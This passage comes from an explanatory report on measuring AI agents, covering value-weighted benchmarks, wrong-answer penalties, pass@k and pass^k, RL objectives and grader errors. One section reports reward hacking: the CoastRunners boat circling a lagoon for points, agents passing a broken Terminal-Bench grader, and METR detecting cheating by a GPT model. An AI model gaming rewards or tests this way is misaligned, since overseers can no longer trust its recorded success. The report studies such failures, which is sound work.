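Successes can differ in value too. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, the files needed, and the work a paid professional delivered. Three people compare the AI agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

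The projects vary widely in price, with an average of $632.60, a median of $200, and some above $10,000. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also report dollars earned, the total price of the projects an agent completed, out of a possible $143,991. These are the results from October 2025, to which this report adds each agent's share of the total value.

| Agent | Automation rate | Dollars earned | Share of value |
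|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 (command line) | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 (computer use) | 0.8% | $858 | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% |

(GPT-5 appears twice because the study ran it both with a command line and with a simulated screen and mouse.)

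Every agent's share of the value was smaller than its share of the projects, because the projects it completed were cheaper than average. The two measures also rank the agents differently. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 with a command line but earned $322 less. GPT-5 with a simulated screen seems to have completed two projects to ChatGPT agent's three, but it earned $338 more. With so few successes, one extra project could reorder most of the table, so the table is better evidence that the two rankings can differ than of which agent is stronger.

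Agents have improved a lot since then, with the best automation rate reaching 16.1% by July 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*). Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved that result, followed by Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3% (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*). The Center for AI Safety, one of the two organizations behind the index, also uses the automation rate as the headline figure in its announcement, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

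A success rate of 16.1% is about 39 projects, but it doesn't determine their share of the total value. They would make up 8% of that value if they cost the same on average as the six that Manus completed, about $287 each, and 16% if their average cost matched that of the whole set.

The gap can be much wider at higher completion rates. In a hypothetical set of 100 projects with the same average and median price as the real ones, 80 are worth $200 each and 20 are worth $2,363 each, for a total of $63,260.

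| | Projects completed | Value completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that does all the small projects | 80% | $16,000, or 25% |
| Agent that does all the large projects | 20% | $47,260, or 75% |

In general,

share of value = completion rate × (average price of completed projects / average price of all projects).

For the first agent this is 0.80 × 200/632.60, or 25%. If long projects are harder for agents than short ones, as seems likely, the completion rate will rise faster than the share of value completed until agents start to complete the long projects.

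Dollars earned also leaves out the cost of failures. Someone has to check each piece of work to find out whether it's any good, which took the evaluators 11.4 minutes on average. At an assumed $50 an hour, each check costs $9.50. A client who had given all 240 projects to Manus would have spent $2,280 on checking to get $1,720 of work, before paying for the agent. At a success rate of 16.1%, the same check on a typical $200 project yields about $32 of work on average, so checking is now worth the cost.

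The failures weren't equally bad, either. Nearly 18% of the agents' deliverables had corrupted files, which a client notices at once. Others had floor plans that didn't match the sketches supplied, which a hurried client might miss and a builder would discover later. Neither the automation rate nor dollars earned distinguishes these failures, though the severity grades in the Princeton reliability study are an attempt to do so.

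### Whether the weights are arbitrary

People who favor the success rate can fairly reply that nobody knows the right penalty for a wrong answer, and that a freelancer's price isn't the value of the work to the client. So a weighted score may only replace one convention with another that looks more scientific.

Kalai and colleagues concede that the harm an error does depends on the situation. Inventing the meaning of an acronym, for example, usually does less harm than inventing the capacity of an elevator. They even say that the targets in a benchmark could be random, as long as the instructions state them. The prices in the Remote Labor Index have problems too. Freelancers reported them from past work, and they aren't adjusted for inflation. One $10,000 project also carries as much weight as 50 typical ones. An agent that completed only that project would have earned nearly six times as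 much as Manus.

However, the success rate also depends on a choice of weights. It gives wrong answers no extra penalty and treats every project as having the same price, and those choices are at least as hard to defend. It makes more sense to check whether the ranking changes over the range of weights a reasonable person might use.

For question answering, this is easy to check. A policy's score at penalty L is

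share correct − L × share wrong,

which is a straight line in L. Two straight lines cross at most once. If one policy has more right answers and fewer wrong ones, it wins at every penalty and the argument about penalties is pointless. Otherwise the ranking changes once, at

L = (difference in share correct) / (difference in share wrong).

Grok 4 beat Claude 4.1 Opus by 3 points on correct answers but had about 8 points more wrong ones, so Claude ranks higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.4 times the credit for a right one. To choose between them, a user only needs to know whether the harm of a wrong answer, relative to the benefit of a right one, is above or below that threshold.

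These are the scores per 100 questions for four models from AA-Omniscience under the penalties that Kalai and colleagues use. They are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

| Penalty | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | −10 | −109 | −406 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 0 | −78 | −312 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 5 | −58 | −245 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | −6 | −50 | −181 |
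| Never answering | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking does not hold. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model with an accuracy of only 16%, goes from last of the four at a penalty of 0 to first at 3. Never answering beats all four once the penalty passes about 1.15. But the order of GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 4.1 Opus is the same at 1, 3 and 9, so anyone who thinks an error is at least as bad as a correct answer is good can rank those three without settling on a number. (The table assumes that the models would answer the same questions at every penalty. A model that responded to the stakes would do better in the right-hand columns.)

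*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compares three commercial systems that answer questions from a customer's documents. The paper reports that OpenAI's system leads at penalties of 1, 2, 4 and 9. Google's system is second and CustomGPT.ai's is third at the first three penalties, but they change places at 9. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which they disclose.

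Those rankings depend on a rule about what counts as an error. For 18 of the 1,000 questions, the answer wasn't in the documents. If a system answered one of these, the study counted the answer as wrong even when it was true. Google's system gave 33 such true answers over three rounds of testing, and the other two gave 6 each. The study reports enough detail to recompute the results without this rule.

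| Penalty | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **As published** | | | | |
| OpenAI | 0.925 | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| Google | 0.916 | 0.875 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 0.840 | 0.815 | 0.767 | 0.645 |
| **Counting true answers as correct** | | | | |
| OpenAI | 0.929 | 0.910 | 0.872 | 0.777 |
| Google | 0.938 | 0.908 | 0.848 | 0.698 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 0.844 | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.665 |

If true answers count as correct, Google's system ranks first at a penalty of 1 and never falls below CustomGPT.ai's. The rule is defensible, since a law firm asking what its own contracts say doesn't want an answer from another source. But it favors the company that employs the researchers, and varying only the size of the penalty wouldn't have shown how much the ranking depended on the rule.

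The Remote Labor Index ranks agents in nearly the same order by automation rate as by dollars earned. Of the 21 possible pairs among the seven agents in the 2025 table, only the two described above change order. Manus comes first on both measures, so it would also come first on any score that mixes the two in fixed proportions. The dispute over prices therefore affects the middle of the table and not the top.

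Even a price that everyone accepted would leave out some of what matters. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness. But they point out that its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that an agent could do a whole job.

### Choosing weights for a particular use

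For a given use, people can mostly settle the disagreement by finding out the facts. Suppose a company is considering letting a model answer customers' questions from memory. Its staff answer all of them today and would still answer any that the model declined, so an abstention is worth 0. If a correct answer saves $5 of staff time and a wrong one costs $15 in refunds and apologies, the penalty is 3. On results like those in the AA-Omniscience table, the company should use none of the four models for this, even if a wrong answer cost only $6.

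Accuracy alone would be a reasonable guide for a student who uses the same models to get ideas and looks everything up afterwards. Such a student might lose only a fifth as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one. At that penalty, 0.2, Grok 4 scores 31, Claude 4.1 Opus 30, GPT-5 29 and Claude 4.5 Haiku 12.

Both would still have to test the models on their own questions. Artificial Analysis chose questions that are hard for current models, so error rates on ordinary questions should be lower. The leading models in its six subject areas came from three different companies.

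How much each success should count depends on what the user wants more of. An agency that bills by the project should add up the prices of the projects completed and subtract the cost of checking. A charity that makes free websites for small clubs may care about how many clubs it helps, in which case a $200 site counts as much as a $2,000 one and the completion rate is the right measure. If the two share a benchmark, they need each project's result and price, because neither the completion rate nor the dollar total can be calculated from the other.

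## Whether the policy gets one attempt or many

Two agents with the same 50% success rate can suit different uses. Suppose one always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest, while the other has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. The second is better for a programmer who can run an agent four times and keep whichever version passes the tests, but a shop that needs the same request handled correctly every time should prefer the first.

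Researchers separate the two cases with three measures:

- pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. It is the ordinary success rate.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds.
- pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed.

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, then pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. The averages for the two agents follow.

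| | Always solves half the tasks | Solves every task half the time |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@4 | 50% | 94% |
| pass^4 | 50% | 6% |

Pass@4 and pass^4 depend on both the average success rate and how much success rates vary between tasks. For a given average, more variation lowers pass@k and raises pass^k.

pass@k came from code generation, where unit tests can pick out a working program. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for customer service, where nobody checks the agent's work before it reaches the customer.

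### Estimating them from a few runs

Suppose a tester runs an agent n times on a task and it succeeds c times. Yao and colleagues give the standard estimates, which the tester then averages over tasks:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The second formula gives the share of sets of k runs that contain only successes.

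If a policy succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, only one of the 45 ways to pick eight runs avoids both failures. The estimate of pass^8, the probability that eight runs all succeed, is therefore 1/45, or 2.2%. Raising the observed success rate of 0.8 to the eighth power instead gives 17%.

The two numbers differ because 80% is an estimate. If the agent's true success rate is exactly 80%, its true pass^8 is 17%. Ten runs will then give 10 successes about 11% of the time, for a pass^8 estimate of 100%. They will give 9 successes 27% of the time, for an estimate of 20%, and 8 successes 30% of the time, for an estimate of 2.2%. With fewer than 8 successes, the estimate is zero. Weighted by their probabilities, these estimates average 17%, the true value, so the estimate is unbiased.

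The observed success rate raised to the eighth power would average 29% over many such tests, because lucky results push it up more than unlucky ones pull it down. This estimate is biased, but it varies less from test to test.

Neither 2.2% nor 17% is a precise estimate for this one task. An agent could easily succeed 8 times in 10 with a true success rate of 60%, which gives a pass^8 of 1.7%, or with a rate of 90%, which gives 43%. The unbiased formula is useful mainly for averages over many tasks, where errors in both directions tend to cancel.

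### Where real agents fall

τ-bench, in its retail version, has 115 tasks such as returning or exchanging an order. A language model plays the customer and phrases the request differently each time, and an attempt succeeds if it leaves the shop's database in the right state and the customer has been told what they needed to know. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of attempts, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If it had been equally good at every task, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. If it had always succeeded or always failed on each task, it would have been 61%. GPT-4o was somewhere between the two agents in the opening example, as real agents generally are.

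Newer agents still show the gap. *E-Bench* (2026) tests agents that change data in real software products and gives no partial credit. The best of 11 models, Kimi-K3, had a success rate of 73.8%, a pass@3 of 87.6% and a pass^3 of 58.8%. These figures imply that it succeeded in all three attempts on 59% of the tasks, in two on 16%, in one on 13% and in none on 12%. For GPT-5.5, pass@3 was 83.0% and pass^3 was 57.6%.

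The gap was wider over ten runs of a computer-use agent, which operates a desktop through screenshots, clicks and typing. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) found a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36% for an agent built on GPT-5. The agent therefore completed roughly 42% of the tasks in at least one run but not in all ten.

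Vague instructions were a clearer cause of inconsistent results than the randomness with which language models choose their words. Removing that randomness helped two smaller agents but made a third worse, lowering its pass^3 from 22% to 17%. Rewriting the tasks to make the success criteria explicit raised GPT-5's pass^3 from 45% to 58% and its success rate from 58% to 68%. When GPT-5 instead got the vague instructions and up to five retries, with no feedback except that the attempt had failed, its success rate rose only to 65%.

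Sometimes retries hardly help because the agent makes the same mistake each time. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 recent models on 97 tasks in industrial data analysis. Many of the tasks require the agent to stop or change course when an early check shows that the data can't support the next step. Depending on the model, pass@3 was between 23% and 37%, and pass^3 between 10% and 29%. Even the model with the highest pass@3 failed all three attempts on 63% of the tasks. On the 18 tasks that called for a different analysis, the models switched to the right one in only 6 of 234 first attempts, and mostly carried on with the analysis that the check had ruled out.

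Repeating a test with the same kind of user can also hide how much success varies between users. In *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026), a customer-support agent passed the same task 100% of the time with some simulated personalities and 50% of the time with others. The experiment had only 19 conversations, so those percentages are very rough, but a pass^k measured with polite users may not hold for impatient ones.

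### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, summarizes an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes at a given success rate. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human. It publishes horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%, and the 80% horizon is shorter because agents succeed more often on short tasks.

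The size of the gap depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve, in which doubling the length of a task always divides the odds of success by the same factor. If that factor is 2, an agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, because 80% success means odds of 4 to 1, which requires a task a quarter as long. Its 95% horizon, at odds of 19 to 1, is just over 3 minutes.

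Now suppose a second agent has a 50% horizon of 90 minutes, but its odds fall by a factor of only 1.41 (the square root of 2) with each doubling. To get odds of 4 to 1, the task must be a sixteenth as long, so the 80% horizon is under 6 minutes. The second agent is better for someone who can discard failures, and the first is better for someone who needs four successes out of five. (Both agents are invented.)

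Like any success rate, an 80% horizon doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks each time. To find out, a tester needs pass^k or the consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues use.

### What training algorithms climb

Most reinforcement learning on math and code uses a program that marks each answer 1 or 0, so the expected reward on a problem is the probability p of solving it. An algorithm that maximizes expected reward over all problems therefore maximizes pass@1 and changes pass@k only as a side effect.

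Some popular algorithms don't optimize exactly that quantity. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several popular algorithms optimize the average over problems of some increasing function h(p). For REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, h(p) is p itself. For rejection sampling, which trains the model on its own correct answers, h(p) is roughly the logarithm of p. For GRPO, which is widely used to train reasoning models, h(p) is roughly the arcsine of the square root of p.

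The slope of h shows how much the algorithm values a small improvement on a problem, depending on how often the model already solves it. The last two rows give the slopes for pass@8 and pass^8. (Only comparisons within a row mean anything, because multiplying h by a constant doesn't change the goal.)

| Objective | Slope at p = 1% | Slope at p = 50% | Slope at p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
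| Rejection sampling | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| GRPO | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| pass@8 | 7.5 | 0.06 | almost 0 |
| pass^8 | almost 0 | 0.06 | 7.5 |

Rejection sampling favors hard problems, as pass@8 does, though less sharply. GRPO favors problems at both ends.

Davis and Recht also show how to derive an algorithm from a chosen h. For pass@8 with groups of eight answers, the algorithm reinforces a correct answer only if the other seven are wrong, because that is the only case in which the answer changes whether the group passes. For pass^8, it reinforces a correct answer only if the other seven are also correct.

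Training directly for pass@8 has drawbacks. If the model solves a problem half the time, its pass@8 is already 99.6%, so further improvement barely raises the training objective, even though a user with one attempt would still fail half the time. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, almost every group of eight contains no correct answer to reinforce.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to p itself. A flexible enough model, perfectly optimized, would answer every problem correctly every time, and this would maximize all of these objectives. That is correct, but models usually fall short of this optimum. If improving on some problems makes a model worse at others, h determines which ones get worse. Davis and Recht acknowledge that the practical effects of choosing h are hard to predict when there are many problems.

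### Why expected reward can narrow a policy

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that training a policy to maximize expected reward concentrates it on a few outcomes, even if others are just as good.

Their theorem is about an idealized policy that picks one outcome directly and improves by following the exact slope of expected reward. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i, and let aᵢ be its reward minus the policy's current average reward. Then for any two outcomes,

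rate of change of log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ × aᵢ − pⱼ × aⱼ.

If two outcomes are equally good and better than average, aᵢ and aⱼ are the same positive number, so the more probable outcome becomes even more probable relative to the other. Intuitively, the policy reinforces that outcome more often because it tries it more often. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) finds the same effect of probability in a similar model of REINFORCE.

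Suppose a policy gives correct answer A 20% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answers, treated here as a single outcome, 70% of the time. According to the equation, when the success rate reaches 90%, the policy gives A 75% of the time and B 15% of the time. At a success rate of 99%, A is at 92.5% and B has fallen to 6.5%. A started out twice as likely as B and is now 14 times as likely, although both earn the same reward.

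Sinha and colleagues' claim that this happens with any optimization algorithm is too strong. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, analyzes a different idealized update, closer to training methods that penalize a model for moving too far from where it began. Under this update, two equally good strategies keep their original ratio, while worse strategies still become less common relative to better ones.

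As a remedy, Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by how often its outcome appears in the current group of attempts. In a test on a grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the corrected version covered all four. In theory, the corrected policy chooses each outcome in proportion to its reward. This doesn't lower the average reward when the best outcomes tie and all others earn zero. But if one outcome earns 1 and another earns 0.5, the policy chooses the worse one a third of the time and averages 0.83 instead of 1. A chemist who wants a varied list of candidate molecules might accept the lower average, but someone with only one attempt wouldn't.

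In the example with answers A and B, the narrowing doesn't reduce pass@k either, since any correct answer will do. It becomes a problem when one strategy is the only way to solve some problems and a different strategy is the only way to solve others. Suppose strategy X solves 60 problems out of 100 and strategy Y solves the other 40. A model that chooses between them at random, with equal chances, has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@4 of 94%. Training for expected reward shifts it toward X. If it now uses X 90% of the time, then

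pass@1 = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%

pass@4 = 0.6 × (1 − 0.1⁴) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.9⁴) = 74%.

Liu proves that, when each strategy is the only one that works on some problems, every gain in pass@1 makes at least one problem less likely to be solved. However, Liu assumes that the policy uses the same mix of strategies on every problem. A language model reads the problem first and can learn to use different strategies for different kinds of problems. The trade-off also disappears if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem. Liu ran no experiments on language models, so how far the theorem applies to them is an empirical question.

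### Whether trained models solve fewer problems

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on math, code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each (k = 1). With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original, or base, models overtook them. On the Minerva math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems at k = 128 than its trained version. Yue and colleagues concluded that training made models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but reduced the range of problems they could solve.

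*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) reports results on two competition problems that show how the curves can cross. The base model solved each problem in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rose from 11% to 41%. But the base model's pass@20 is about 90%, while the trained model's stays at 50% if zero successes in 128 attempts means that it never solves the second problem.

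A smaller finding fits the idea that training mostly makes solutions the model can already produce more likely. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before training and right after it. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved all 29 at least once.

Critics first questioned what a success at large k means, since a model that guesses numbers will eventually guess the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reproduced the crossing, then counted an answer only if the reasoning behind it was also correct, and found that flawed solutions had inflated the base model's score. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the reasoning for the 25 hardest school-level problems that the base model solved.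 They found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also saw the crossing on coding problems, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass every test.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes reporting the share of problems that a model solves in at least a threshold fraction of its attempts. Raising the threshold excludes problems that the model solves only by occasional lucky guesses. The share is 50% at every threshold for the agent that always solves the same half of its tasks and never the rest, while for the agent that solves every task half the time, it is 100% up to a threshold of 50% and zero above that.

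A more basic objection is that many published crossings may not be real. Yang retested nine trained models with the usual limits on answer length, and only one showed a statistically supported crossing, and only narrowly. The length limit distorted the comparison. When Yang capped answers at about 8,000 tokens (word fragments), the base model ran out of room in 31% of its attempts and a trained model called DeepScaleR in 12%. The two curves didn't cross at that limit. They appeared to cross at 16,000 tokens, but the evidence became convincing only at 32,000. The limit also affects pass@1, because training partly improves a model's ability to finish within the limit, as *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) also notes.

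Some crossings remained under the stricter test. On 1,060 new competition problems with the 32,000-token limit, two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model between about 10 and 60 attempts, while two with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss. Yang also trained a small model with four versions of GRPO, and all four fell behind at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A version trained to imitate worked solutions stayed ahead throughout.

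The losses came from a small minority of problems. Training made hard problems easier on average, but 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could sometimes solve became apparently unsolvable, because the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. It usually failed to recover even when Yang started it with as many as 4,096 tokens of a correct solution.

Pass@k can also hide gains, because losses on some problems offset gains on others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. The model became able to solve some problems that it initially couldn't solve in 256 attempts, but lost the ability to solve others. Training only on the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise reported more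 consistent gains near k = 256 from training on a planned sequence of problems than from standard training.

*KARL* (2026) reports a larger gain in agents trained to search for information. The trained model's best result in two attempts beat the base model's best in 16. That is a substantial practical improvement, but it doesn't rule out the base model overtaking the trained one at 200 attempts, where Yang's small models fell behind.

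Reinforcement learning can make a model fail at large k on some problems it could previously solve, but Yue and colleagues' broader claim that it can't make new problems solvable looks too strong. The most careful evidence for the loss comes from small models and math problems. For most users the loss would matter only if they could run hundreds of attempts and reliably recognize the right answer.

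### What a retry costs and who checks the answer

Those two conditions largely determine which k to report. Suppose a finished job is worth $200, and each attempt costs $10 to run and check. Another attempt is worth making if its chance of success is above 5%.

That chance falls with every failure, because each failure is evidence that the agent can't do the task. Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 2% of the time on the rest, and nobody knows in advance which kind a task is. The first attempt has a 46% chance of success. After one failure, the chance for the next attempt drops to 10%, which still makes it worthwhile. After two, it is 3%, so the user should give up, and pass@2 is the figure to look at. By contrast, an agent with a 50% chance on every task keeps that chance after any number of failures.

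The calculation assumes that the user can recognize a success. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and also lets through 5% of wrong ones, and the user keeps trying until it accepts something. The odds that the accepted answer is correct are

p / (1 − p) × 1 / 0.05,

or 20 times the odds for a single attempt. If p is 50%, the accepted answer is correct 95% of the time. If p is 1%, it is correct only 17% of the time. The problems that need a large k are therefore the ones that need the best checker. A formal proof that a computer can verify comes close to that standard, but a quick read by a tired employee doesn't.

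Retries can also do damage. The pass@k metric assumes that attempts are independent, but a second attempt to refund a customer starts with the account as the first attempt left it.

When nobody checks the output, pass@1 is the right measure if the harm from failures adds up, and pass^k is the right measure if one failure is enough to ruin the whole outcome. A shop that handles 1,000 separate requests and pays $15 for each mistake can calculate its expected bill from pass@1 alone, and with either of the 50% agents that bill is $7,500. But if the same customer makes the same request every month and will leave after the first mistake, the shop needs pass^k, with k equal to the number of months it hopes to keep the customer.

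The same is true of a task with several steps, where one failure can be as final as the loss was for the bettor who staked everything. If a payroll run has eight steps and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole run succeeds only 66% of the time. For the run to succeed 95% of the time, each step must succeed about 99.4% of the time, which means raising its odds of success from 19:1 to about 155:1.

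## Whether the recorded success or reward is the outcome people wanted

The comparisons so far assume that the recorded results accurately reflect the outcome people wanted. Often the recorded result is a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for that outcome. An agent can earn a high score without achieving the outcome, and a grader can reject work that does achieve it. Running more trials gives a more precise estimate of the average reward or success rate, but it does not correct these errors.

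### A high score without finishing the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. Most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, and used the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and hitting other boats, but its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players.

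This agent had a higher expected reward than people but finished few if any races. Potential-based shaping would not have helped, because the problem was in the original reward.

Language-model agents also pass tests without doing the task. On one task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line, a broken setup caused the grader to accept wrong outputs. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that agents passed that task 53.3% of the time before the repair and 36.7% afterwards. The drop suggests that nearly a third of the recorded successes were false. Some models also cheat. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

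### Passing the tests and being merged

Many coding benchmarks grade an agent's work with automated tests that a person wrote for their own solution to the same problem. The maintainers of a software project, who decide which changes to merge, also want readable code, documentation and new tests.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic tests with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points). METR reviewed 15 of its changes by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. One of the four didn't do the task correctly. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had problems with documentation or formatting.

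The agent had still done much of the work. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed, compared with the 1.3 hours the tasks originally took the maintainers. These are rough guesses from a handful of cases, and METR's own staff reviewed the changes.

In a larger follow-up, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three projects review 296 changes by five models. The changes addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their judgments.

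To measure that inconsistency, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with an acceptance rate of 34% would therefore score 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below the pass rates from automatic tests, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

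Some rejections were for style, but others were because the change didn't fix the problem or broke other code. GPT-5 had substantially more trouble with code quality than the Claude models did, so a pass didn't mean the same thing for every model. METR cautions that the agents had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and later models may do better.

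### Correct work marked wrong

Grading errors can also make agents look worse than they are. In the Princeton reliability study, Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in them in 2025. They report that accuracy rose on the remaining 26 tasks. The agents' stated confidence also matched their results better, because a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident.

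A separate audit by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%, implying an average under 2% on the faulty half. The audit began with tasks that agents almost never solved, and removing such tasks raises scores even if they are hard but not faulty. But the researchers checked each task by hand, and Cuadron and colleagues had independently found many of the same faults.

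One wrong entry in an answer key can fail a correct run. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked for the total cost of the others, which were $402 and $306. The agent made the right changes to the database and answered $708. The grader failed the run because the answer didn't contain 1628, the number in the answer key.

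SWE-bench Verified has similar faults. The research organization Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of its problems were flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. According to The Decoder, OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate their scores.

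In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, OpenAI explains how tests become too strict. Developers write them to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different change that solves the same problem.

METR's maintainers found far fewer wrongful rejections. For 27 issues, they reviewed changes that had failed the tests, and they found a valid change for only one issue. OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR looked for correct solutions that the tests had rejected. The two results are compatible because a solution that fails a flawed test can also be wrong.

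*ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) found the same pattern in a data-processing benchmark. Of 81 failed tasks, 67 involved at least one error in the benchmark, such as an answer key that expected 4.41 where the agent had reasonably given 0.0441. But the agent also made mistakes in all but 12 of the failed tasks, and correcting the benchmark raised its score only from 22.7% to 32.5%.

### When grading errors change a ranking

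Let p be the true success rate, a the share of real failures that the grader passes, and b the share of real successes that it fails. Then

recorded success rate = p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × a = a + p × (1 − a − b).

If a grader passes the same fraction a of failures and rejects the same fraction b of successes for every policy, and a + b is less than 1, the recorded success rates rank the policies correctly. For example, when a is 5% and b is 10%, true success rates of 60% and 40% are recorded as 56% and 39%. But if the grader passes 40% of the weaker policy's failures, that policy's recorded rate rises to 60%, above the better policy's 56%.

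METR's division by 68% is the same formula with a = 0 and b = 32%. It assumes the maintainers reject some good changes but never accept a bad one. If they accept some bad ones, the models' true rates are lower than METR's adjusted figures.

Error rates vary between models. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examines seven airline tasks in τ²-bench for which the airline's policy supports more than one reading. For example, the policy lets passengers with the cheapest tickets upgrade their cabin, and lets passengers with other tickets change flights. It doesn't say whether a passenger may upgrade in order to change flights, but the answer key accepts only one reading.

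GPT-5 succeeded in 32% of its attempts at these seven tasks, compared with 64.5% on the other 43. For Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, the difference was only about 5 points. Leaving out the seven tasks widens GPT-5's overall lead over Kimi from 12.5 points to 16.2. Each model made only 28 attempts at the ambiguous tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain. τ³-bench, a revised version of the benchmark, changed 29 of the 50 tasks, including all seven, but kept the same policy and gave opposite answers in two tasks that depend on the upgrade rule.

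Even when the ranking survives, a grading error can reverse the decision about whether to use a policy. Suppose a policy has a recorded success rate of 95%, but the grader misses half of its failures. Its true success rate is then 90%, so its odds of success are 9 to 1 instead of 19 to 1. If a failure costs 15 times what a success gains, the expected rewards are

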